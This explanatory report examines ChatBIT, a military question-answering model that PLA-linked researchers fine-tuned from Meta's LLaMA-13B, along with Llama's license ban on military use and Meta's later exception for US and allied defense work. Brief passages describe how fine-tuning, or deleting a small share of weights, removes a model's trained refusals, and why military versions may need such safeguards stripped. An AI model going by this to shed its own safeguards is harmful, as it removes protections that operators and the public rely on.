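# ChatBIT, Llama's ban on military use and Meta's exception for US defense

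## Llama's license and the case for open release before November 2024

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that generate text) that Meta has offered for download since 2023. On November 1, 2024, Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military question-answering model, ChatBIT, on Llama. Llama's terms forbid military use. Three days later, Meta announced a defense exception allowing US national security agencies and their contractors to use the same models. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, listed Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the partners. Much of the argument that followed was about choices Meta had made in the previous twenty months.

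### Open weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Setting these numbers through training is the expensive part. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Such models are called closed, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best known in 2024. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta calls Llama "open source", a label that many programmers reject. As Meyer explained, Llama does not meet the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, because Meta withholds its training data and restricts what people may do with the model. The ban on military use is one of those restrictions.

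Most groups that want a specialized model start with an existing one, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that fine-tuning takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, and expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) cite an experiment in which just deleting 3% of a model's weights was enough to remove them.

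Meta cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. It can take the files off its own site and ask hosting services such as Hugging Face to do the same, but people who already have a copy can share it, for instance over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up only about 26 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Meta also cannot see how people use the model, because it runs on their own machines and sends nothing back to Meta. OpenAI, by contrast, told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups using ChatGPT for cyber operations, which it could do partly because the groups had to go through its service. Takedown requests may still have some effect on very large open models, since these usually need a commercial data center.

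### From the first LLaMA to Llama 3.2

Meta released the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta approved applicants case by case, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) quotes its description of who could apply: academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories "around the world". Those given access had to accept Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which allowed only non-commercial research. This first license already forbade using, copying or modifying the model for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", with no exception for any country's forces. It also forbade doing so for surveillance or biometric processing, and it forbade passing the model to anyone on a government list of restricted parties.

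The arrangement lasted a week before someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that copies spread quickly, and *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts how users put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face while Meta filed takedown requests. From then on, people outside the research license also had LLaMA. In June 2023 Hawley (2023) and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They argued that Meta should have foreseen this, given how few protections the release had. They also asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution and end use.

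With Llama 2, released on July 18, 2023, Meta stopped limiting access to researchers and allowed free commercial use. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) still protected Meta commercially by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license and by barring anyone from using Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. Fortune (2023) found the first condition ironic given the company's talk of openness. Meta now listed the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the license requires every user to follow.

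Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and Llama 3.1 on July 23. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a lawyer's comparison, shows that Meta dropped the ban on improving other language models from the 3.1 license. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta replaced it with a rule that the names of derived models must begin with "Llama". Llama 3.2, released on September 25, was the newest version when the ChatBIT story broke, and Meta's *Use Policy* for it still banned military use. Over nineteen months, Meta dropped the limit to non-commercial research, the ban on improving other models and the flat ban on surveillance, but it kept the ban on military use throughout.

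Pomfret and Pang identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 13B but dated it to February 2023, when only the first LLaMA existed. Both models' licenses ruled out military use, so the discrepancy does not affect whether such use was permitted.

### What the military clause forbids

Under item 2(a) of Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", or for materials and activities that fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

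ITAR is the set of State Department rules governing the export of American weapons and of related services and technical data. The reference to ITAR bars users from applying Llama to work the regulations cover, but it does not make Llama itself a controlled weapon. The restriction mostly affects Americans, such as engineers at US defense contractors, who may handle ITAR-controlled drawings every day. A Chinese army researcher working on Chinese equipment would seldom need to consider ITAR.

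The clause sits under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", next to illegal drugs, guns and the operation of heavy machinery. The first license had no such heading. The heading continues with "including" and then lists the military uses, so the natural reading is that Meta considered all of them dangerous. A contractor's lawyer could still argue that the ban doesn't cover military work that poses no such risk, such as translation or keeping aircraft maintenance records. That argument would be harder to make for a tool that gathers and processes intelligence, because the list names espionage.

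The clause has no nationality in it either. As written, it applied to the Pentagon exactly as it applied to the PLA.

Such bans were not standard in the industry. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found explicit weapons bans in only seven, including Meta's. OpenAI had reportedly removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses that January to allow partnerships with armed forces. Meta's policy was also one of the longest among developers of open models, with 44 distinct prohibitions. Klyman's explanation for such long lists is that a developer that cannot enforce its policy against individual users gives up little by adding another ban.

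### Why enforcement is weak

Formally, Meta can end the license or sue. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta terminate the agreement with anyone in breach, who must then delete the model and stop using it. Disputes go to California courts under California law. The first LLaMA license was stricter about termination, since a breach ended it automatically.

These remedies are of very little use against a foreign military. Meta cannot detect breaches itself, so its policy asks the public to report violations by email (to LlamaUseReport, at Meta's domain). That may work when a company advertises what it has built. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its developers described it in an academic paper. If an army published nothing, they would have no violation to report. Even if Meta learned of a breach and terminated the license, it would only be telling the user to delete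 files that Meta cannot reach. Meta could sue and win a judgment in California, but it would then have to get Chinese courts to enforce it against institutes of China's own army, which it seems very unlikely to try.

It is uncertain whether Llama's license is enforceable, even inside the United States. A software license permits uses that the owner could otherwise forbid under copyright. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable, because courts could well treat them as purely functional, a long list of numbers computed by a machine. If so, Meta may have nothing to license. It could rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only those who entered into it, and a person who gets the weights from a stranger's torrent may never have dealt with Meta. Meta's license tries to solve this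 problem by treating use of the model as acceptance. Whether a court would agree is an open question, partly because developers have never asked one to decide. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, even when suitable cases arose. When people violated the terms of open image generators by making fake sexual pictures of real people, the San Francisco City Attorney sued, rather than the developers. Nearly two years later, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent on whether weights are copyrightable.

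The clause still had some effect. Klyman expects private companies to comply with such policies even if nobody enforces them, because their lawyers dislike the risk. Rather perversely, the ban could do almost nothing to stop the PLA from using Llama but could keep Lockheed Martin away from it, because Lockheed Martin has a legal department, assets in the United States and every reason to stay on good terms with Meta.

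### The case for release in July 2024

Zuckerberg made his case in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Much of it concerns software developers and Meta's own business, but in one passage he answers those who wanted American models closed to keep them from China. He argued that this would not work because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent theft. He thought a world of closed models would leave the best AI with a few large companies and hostile governments, while startups and universities went without, and would make the United States more likely to lose its lead. He preferred an open ecosystem in which American companies worked closely with the US government and its allies so that those governments benefited first.

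The argument depends mostly on the premise about theft, which supports less than Zuckerberg concluded from it. Even if Chinese intelligence could steal any model it wanted, it would be unlikely to give the files to every university department with an idea for a military chatbot, whereas a public release reaches all of them on the same day. The premise is a good reason to doubt that secrecy would keep the best models from the Chinese state, but a weaker reason to believe that release adds nothing. Zuckerberg was also open about Meta's interest in release. The company's business does not depend on selling access to its models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

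Zuckerberg's reasoning about China did not depend on the military clause, since he assumed that adversaries would get the models anyway. Yet Meta did present its policy to the government as a safeguard. When NTIA asked in early 2024 whether open models could harm equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the Llama 2 policy's ban on certain high-risk uses, in a reply that Henderson and Lemley quote. The military clause also shut out the US armed forces, even though Zuckerberg wanted companies to help the US government. He has continued to argue for open models since then. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he called for removing hurdles to American open models and opposed restricting access to foreign ones.

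NTIA published its report on July 30, a week after the essay. President Biden had ordered it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. It assessed open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an open model helps an attacker no more than a closed model or a search engine would, it adds no marginal risk. A decision to restrict future models also has to compare them with the open models already released, because nobody can withdraw those.

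NTIA was blunter than Zuckerberg about foreign militaries. It warned that "countries of concern" could build American open models into their military and intelligence work, with possible uses including target recognition, combat simulation and strategic decision-making. Some foreign actors were already experimenting with this. Free weights would also save them part of the cost of training, which would undercut the US export controls on advanced chips that are meant to make training harder. NTIA added that use restrictions in licenses can be hard to enforce.

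Even so, the agency advised against restrictions for the time being. It did not know how much American open models added to the military research other countries could do by themselves. The state-linked groups that OpenAI had caught were using a closed model, which suggested that closing models would not end such use. If other countries kept publishing capable models, an American restriction would leave the risk in place while slowing safety research and pushing talent and investment elsewhere. Open American models also had strategic value, since foreign developers who built on them would be less likely to build on a competitor's.

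NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. It said the government should collect evidence on specific risks, set thresholds in advance, and step in if a risk crossed them. This evidence would include how long open models took to match the abilities of the best closed ones, because policymakers have that long to act before a capability becomes impossible to withdraw.

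Zuckerberg and NTIA thus opposed restrictions in the same month for different reasons. Zuckerberg held that closing models could not work against China because he expected China to get them anyway, so a Chinese military model built on Llama would do little to refute him. NTIA's position was provisional and could change with new evidence. The agency said that the available evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor permanently ruling out restrictions. It also conceded that, under its plan, proof that a model was too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release.

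## What the ChatBIT paper did and what Reuters reported

### The paper and its authors

The ChatBIT paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is a seven-page article published in June 2024 in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The researchers wanted a model that could help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence work based on public material such as news reports and technical papers, and is unrelated to open-source software. They wrote that existing language models hallucinate badly, meaning they produce fluent but false statements, and that military analysts could not use the models' answers directly.

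ChatBIT was a joint project of four university researchers and two army researchers. The paper's first author, Zhang Huaping, and two others are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and the fourth is at Minzu University of China. The army researchers work at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body: Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The paper acknowledges one grant, from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, credits the model to the Academy's researchers and leaves out the four university authors.

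The Academy had a reason to want such a model. In November 2023, researchers at Geng's center wrote about using generative AI for intelligence on defense science and technology, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. The obstacles they listed included a lack of language models designed for that work and too little suitable text to train one.

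Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, on about 100,000 dialogue records they gathered online. They seem to have used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), since Cheung cites their paper when describing it. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices that adjust the model's responses, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

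They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that a group from mostly American universities had also fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. The group announced it in the LMSYS blog post *Vicuna* (2023). The choice was sensible in that two models with the same base should differ mainly because of their fine-tuning. But Vicuna was also easy to beat, since it was over a year old by the time the paper came out and its developers had not trained it for military questions.

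### What BLEU and ROUGE count

ChatBIT beat Vicuna on four automatic scores, all of which count the words a model's answer shares with a reference answer. The scores normally run from 0 to 100.

| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and runs of up to four words in the answer that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short answers | 2.39 points |
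| ROUGE-1 | Single words that both contain | 3.21 points |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighboring words that both contain | 2.26 points |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 points |

Researchers developed BLEU to score machine translations and ROUGE to score summaries. Neither is specific to military matters, though Cheung calls them "military-relevant benchmarks".

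A made-up question about a missile shows how ROUGE-1 works. The reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometers", which has eight words. One model answers "The missile has a range of 900 kilometers". Seven of its eight words match, so its precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and its recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer) are both 7/8. ROUGE-1 usually combines the two as twice the number of matches divided by the total number of words in both texts, here 14/16, or 87.5 points. Another model answers "It can hit targets 300 kilometers away". Only "300" and "kilometers" match, so it gets 4/15, or 26.7 points. The first answer is wrong about the range, the only fact that matters, but scores more than three times as high as the second, which is right. The other scores in the table would also rank the wrong answer higher.

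ChatBIT's leads are also small. If the answer and the reference each have fifty words, a lead of 3.21 points on ROUGE-1 means between one and two more matching words. The leads are also hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives only the differences, not the scores, and a rise from 10 to 13 would be more impressive than one from 50 to 53.

Some of ChatBIT's lead may come from the style of its answers. Fine-tuning trains a model to phrase its answers like those in its training set. If the reference answers came from the same collection as ChatBIT's training records, or from similar websites, ChatBIT's answers would share more words with them than Vicuna's would, even if they were no more accurate.

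Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the scores that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military topics. The scores don't support that conclusion. A later paper, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), compared ROUGE with human judgments of whether models' answers were factually correct. When ROUGE flagged an answer as a hallucination, it was usually right, but it missed many of the hallucinations that people had found. Judgments by a second language model matched the human ones much more closely. Zhang and colleagues had set out to solve hallucination, so ROUGE was a poor way to measure whether they had succeeded.

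The paper's sample answers, which Cheung summarizes, are better evidence of accuracy. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. Asked how to measure a weapon system's contribution to combat power, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples suggest that the fine-tuning helped, but there are only two, and developers tend to publish examples in which their model does well.

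Even a reliable measure of correctness wouldn't show how useful ChatBIT is to the military. An officer with a search engine can also find out what the Army Research Laboratory does, and Zhang and colleagues' four scores don't measure whether ChatBIT would make that officer faster or better informed. According to Haver, the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an article in August 2024 arguing that large models can serve as encyclopedias but can draw only on their training data, so judging a battlefield still depends on fresh intelligence. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of dialogues doesn't remove that limit.

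### Where the "90%" figure came from

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's "ChatGPT-4". Cheung wrote more cautiously that Vicuna "allegedly" reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. A reader could easily conclude that the PLA had a military model close to the best American one of 2023.

The figure goes back to Vicuna's announcement of March 30, 2023. LMSYS used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from Vicuna and four other chatbots, one of which was ChatGPT. It then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from Vicuna and one from a rival, and had it rate each out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. ChatGPT got 693 points in total and Vicuna 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's score. GPT-4 was not one of the chatbots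 tested, and ChatGPT's standard model at the time was the weaker GPT-3.5.

LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90% in its title and said the figure came from a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. The other totals show that a percentage on this scale means little. Vicuna's total varied with its opponent, from 704 next to Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford, to 638 next to ChatGPT. Plain LLaMA-13B, which Meta had not trained to hold a conversation, still got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. A model with 92% of ChatGPT's points may therefore be much less capable than ChatGPT.

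The same group later ran a more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 competed as separate models, and 58 human experts judged answers alongside the language models.

Vicuna's training data gave another reason to distrust general impressions of its quality. The data consisted of conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online, so Vicuna was a product of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this approach. Crowd workers at first rated such imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the imitations had closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy.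 Human raters missed the difference, and GPT-4 may have missed it too.

ChatBIT's answers on military topics shared slightly more words with the reference answers than Vicuna's did, and Vicuna had earned 92% of ChatGPT's points on 80 general questions. These results can't be combined to compare ChatBIT with GPT-4, because the two tests used different questions and different kinds of score.

### Which Llama it was

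ChatBIT was almost certainly based on the first LLaMA, not Llama 2. The paper's abstract names the base model as LLaMA-13B, and Haver also gives it as Llama 13B. The confusion began with the first version of the Reuters story, which named Llama 2 but gave the first LLaMA's release month. The Japan Times ran a version with "an earlier Llama 2 13B" and no date, and Pakistan Today ran one with "an earlier Llama 13B", so Reuters seems to have corrected the story in steps. Cheung also mistakenly described the 13B model as based on Llama 2, while citing Meta's paper of February 2023 and a training set of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), both of which belong to the first LLaMA.

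Both licenses forbade the project, but the first leaves ChatBIT's developers less room to argue because it lacks the later license's heading about bodily harm. Meta also extended the first license's military ban to anything derived from the model and any data it produced, so the ban covered ChatBIT's answers as well as its weights. The permission for non-commercial research would not have helped, since it was subject to that ban.

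It is also unclear whether the team had any agreement with Meta. The older license covered only applicants Meta had approved, so if the team took its copy from the leaked torrent, it may never have accepted Meta's terms. Legitimate copies of Llama 2 were much easier to get.

### The Reuters story and the other Chinese studies

Pomfret and Pang based their Reuters story on three papers and interviews with analysts. One paper was about ChatBIT, one about jamming radar and one about policing. Cheung, whose survey came out the same day, told them that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. The survey covers more studies than the Reuters story.

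The jamming study came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker that the United States lists as having ties to the PLA. Its researchers used Llama 2 in simulated air combat, where an aircraft defends itself by disrupting enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama chose the general settings for the jamming, and a second program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. The second program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Adding Llama raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent. The researchers define the reward themselves, so the gain shows that the jammer did better by the simulation's rules. Its performance against a real radar would depend on how closely the simulation resembles one.

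Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI*, in the South China Morning Post, covers what appears to be the same paper. He described the work as a joint project of AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the first published research to apply a language model directly to weapons. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, the system converted sensor readings into text for the language model and the model's decisions back into commands, for example to make false targets appear on an enemy's radar screen. It could change its strategy up to ten times a second. This is much closer to combat than a question-answering tool like ChatBIT, so it is a little odd that ChatBIT got the headlines.

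Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker under US sanctions, explored using language models such as Llama 2 in computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that soldiers face in training exercises. The model would make decisions for these forces and vary their behavior to make exercises less predictable. One of the researchers' illustrations shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is over five times the size of ChatBIT's base model.

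In the policing studies, which concern domestic security, researchers proposed using Llama-based models to summarize incident reports, sort events by type and help police decide which to answer first. The models would use sources such as social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. One study drew on the experience of the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

None of this is evidence that a Llama-based model was in military service. Cheung placed the policing and jamming work under a heading with the word "Deployed", but the text below it describes a simulation and techniques under study, and The Decoder reported that the AVIC system was still in testing. Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers had not specified whether ChatBIT was in use. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities, and neither China's Defence Ministry nor the researchers and their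 institutions replied to its questions. The paper presents strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in the future. By Cheung's account, the researchers argue that the model was ready for tasks such as answering military questions and supporting operations, but they were judging their own product. Haver warns that developers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work. For signs that parts of the PLA were beginning to use generative AI in intelligence work, Haver relied on procurement records, which at least show that someone was paying for a system.

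### Meta's replies

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". She was right that the use was unauthorized, but she probably cited the wrong document for ChatBIT, which was built on the first Llama. Meta had no separate acceptable use policy before Llama 2. Her answer fits the AVIC and NORINCO studies, which used Llama 2.

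Meta also sent a statement, which appears in the version Pakistan Today published. A spokesperson said the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American open model was irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. "Outdated" is fair, since by November 2024 Meta had replaced the first LLaMA several times over, and Llama 2 as well. "Single" fits ChatBIT, but separate groups in the wider set of studies worked on at least two generations of the model.

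Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much. She called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. But the two figures come from different stages of training. Models train on trillions of tokens during pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which they learn language and general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not need to repeat that stage because Meta had already pretrained Llama.

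ChatBIT's training set was of a normal size for fine-tuning. LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations, and Alpaca's developers used 52,000 examples. ChatBIT's set was over 40 percent larger than Vicuna's by count, although a single record may be much shorter than a conversation. Vicuna's 70,000 conversations were enough for GPT-4 to rate its answers above plain LLaMA's on more than 90 percent of the questions.

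Fine-tuning also costs far less than training the base model. LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna-13B in one day on eight graphics processors, or about 190 processor-hours, for roughly $300. LMSYS puts the training of LLaMA-13B at 135,000 processor-hours, some 700 times as much. ChatBIT's computing costs are unknown, but if they were similar to Vicuna's, Meta did nearly all of the computation behind the model. A project that cheap would be weak evidence of a serious commitment by the PLA, since a university department could have paid for it out of a small grant.

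Pineau's conclusion may still be correct for a different reason. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that this kind of fine-tuning did little to improve abilities that the training data did not cover, and that developers would gain more from a better base model. ChatBIT could therefore have become better at the kind of military questions in its 100,000 training records but remained a small model from early 2023 in most other respects.

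## Meta's exception for US defense and its licenses up to October 2026

### What Clegg announced

Meta announced the defense exception on November 4, 2024, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the companies supporting them. The 14 partners he listed included two arms makers, Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Eight were software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Palantir, Scale AI, Snowflake and Databricks), and the other four were the consultancies and government contractors Deloitte, Booz Allen, Leidos and Accenture Federal Services. Meta made the same exception for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United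 States as part of the Five Eyes.

Among the partners, Oracle was building a tool that condenses aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can find faults faster. Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its internal AI platform, the AI Factory, to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI, which prepares training data and builds AI systems for government, was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on secure clouds, and IBM was bringing them to agencies that run their own data centers. The Deloitte projects that Clegg described concerned education, energy and small business.

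Only some of these uses clearly needed an exception. Scale AI's did, because planning operations is military under any interpretation of the license. Lockheed Martin could have argued that software for business processes endangers nobody and so falls outside the military clause.

Clegg mostly argued for open models in general. He expected a global open standard for AI to emerge, as happened with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. That standard would be built into infrastructure, manufacturing and finance around the world, and he wanted it to be American. China was investing heavily in open models to get ahead. Government use of Llama would help establish American models more widely.

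Linux and Android are awkward examples for Meta because their open-source licenses let anyone, including the PLA, use the code for any purpose. That freedom is probably part of the reason so many companies and governments built on them. Llama's license prohibited a long list of uses. If Clegg was right about how standards spread, Meta had a reason to lift those restrictions for everyone. He had separate reasons for favoring the United States and its closest allies, based on Meta's loyalties and those countries' commitments to international law.

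In his post, Clegg did not mention ChatBIT, Llama's ban on military use, or the fact that Meta was making an exception to it. He described China as a rival developer of open models, but not as a user of Meta's models.

### Whether the Reuters report caused it

Meta almost certainly decided on the exception before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, although it announced the exception three days after the report, with a weekend in between. On October 30, two days before the report, Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that Meta was working with the public sector on adopting Llama across the US government. According to Clegg, the partners' projects were already under way, and Lockheed Martin's was in place. Scale AI announced a military chatbot, Defense Llama, on the same day as Clegg's post. It is very unlikely that Meta lined up 14 companies, and that Scale AI built the chatbot, over a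 weekend.

Meta had more than three days' notice. The Reuters story included Meta's replies, so the reporters must have contacted the company before November 1, and perhaps before the earnings call. But a few extra days would not have been enough time for projects that probably took months.

The report may still have affected when Meta published the post and how Clegg framed it, though only people inside Meta could say whether it did. A story about Chinese army researchers using an American model for free gave Meta a good reason to show that American forces were getting it too.

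Meta's partners were already working on military uses of Llama while its published terms forbade such uses and Meta was telling Reuters that the PLA's use broke those terms. The partners presumably had private permission, but outsiders could not have known that before November 4.

### How Meta grants permission

Meta did not write the exception into its policies. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), released with the model in April 2025, five months after Clegg's post, still bans military use in item 2(a) and exempts no country. The clause is longer than in the Llama 3 policy because it also covers activities subject to two US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The Llama 3 policy, as Meta posted it in August 2026, still had the military clause and no exception.

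Any "government agency, government partner, or other entity" can email Meta a detailed request for permission if the license or policy forbids its planned use, according to the company's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers. Meta decides case by case. The FAQ gives no criteria and doesn't require applicants to be American, so in principle an institute of the PLA could also apply.

This arrangement is legally ordinary, since a company can always waive the terms of its own license. But a small contractor could read Clegg's post as permission for every company that supports US defense work, or read the FAQ as requiring it to ask first. Meta would have trouble suing an American contractor after publishing that post, so the risk is small, but a cautious lawyer would still want permission by email. Because the procedure is private, nobody else can tell from the published terms which armed forces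 may use Llama.

Besides a waiver of the ban on military use, a contractor may need one for item 1(h) of the Llama 4 policy, which forbids removing safety measures or usage restrictions. A military model has to answer questions about bombs and targets that a general chatbot may refuse, so its developers may have to train it to answer them.

Meta confirms in the same FAQ that it cannot see how people use a downloaded model. It therefore has to judge a request on the applicant's own description, and if the agency later used the model for something else, Meta would find out only if somebody told it.

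The policy also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, under the same heading as the military clause. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid, and says the policy prohibits this whatever government certifications the company holds. The company could presumably also email Meta to ask for an exception, but Meta publicly invited arms makers to use Llama and made no such announcement for power companies.

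### Objections and Meta's answers

Meta authorized the United States and some of its allies to use Llama for military purposes, and told Reuters that the PLA had no authorization. One complaint is that Meta applies its ban selectively, though it has not enforced the clause against anyone discussed here. A company is free to choose its licensees, and Clegg explained that Meta, as an American company, wants to support the security of the United States and its allies. He also pointed to American commitments to international law and to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States and many of its allies support.

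Those are reasonable grounds for preferring one army to another, but they are harder to reconcile with the reason given in the policy for the ban, the risk of death or injury. A model that helps plan an attack is just as dangerous to the people under attack when the planners are American. Since November 2024, the ban has in practice applied only to armies Meta doesn't approve of, and it would be more candid of Meta to say so in the policy.

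The exception also weakened Meta's claim that Llama is open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor, which the military clause already did. It also rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and Meta was now treating users differently according to which government they served. Clegg still used the term "open source" throughout his post. Meta seems more careful in its FAQ, where it does not say yes when asked whether Llama models are open source. It calls the license "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

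Reliability is a more practical worry, and the best-known evidence concerns Defense Llama, which Scale AI built by fine-tuning Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy. Scale AI offered the model to users in controlled government systems. Its advertising showed a user asking which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage. In November 2024, The Intercept, an American investigative news site, showed the chatbot's answer to weapons and targeting experts, who judged it worthless. The right weapon depends on how thick the walls are, what is next to the building and how the fuze is set. The question included none of these details, and a useful assistant would have asked for them.

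Scale AI replied that an example on a marketing page did not represent what the deployed model produces. That is a fair point, because The Intercept had examined one advertised answer and had no access to the product. But Scale AI had presumably picked an example that it thought would impress military customers, and the problem was obvious to people who had done the job. ChatBIT's developers also chose the two sample answers they published. Outsiders cannot tell how either model performs in daily use, and the stakes are higher for Defense Llama because the advertised question was about where to drop a bomb.

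Clegg put the responsibility for safety on the countries that use AI for national security, which he said should do so ethically and lawfully. It is hard to see who else could take it, since Meta cannot observe how the model is used. This also means Meta gave permission without being able to vouch for the result.

### Wider access in 2025

Other AI companies were also moving toward defense work. Three days after Clegg's post, Anthropic announced that it would supply its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

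In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, approved Llama for use across federal agencies. Civilian agencies had never needed a military exception, but the approval meant that each agency no longer had to check the model itself. That month Meta also extended access for national security work to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

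The European part of this extension appears to conflict with Meta's published terms. The Llama 4 policy grants companies based in the European Union no rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and every Llama 4 model Meta released is multimodal. To use Llama 4, a French defense contractor would therefore need Meta to waive both the ban on military use and the exclusion of EU companies.

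Meta does not appear to have published a review of the ChatBIT episode. It could have reported how many violations people had emailed in, what it did about them, and which governments had asked for exceptions and received them. Without that information, outsiders cannot know whether Meta ever acted on the emailed reports. A review could have added little about the PLA's use of Llama beyond what the researchers had published.

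### From Llama to Muse

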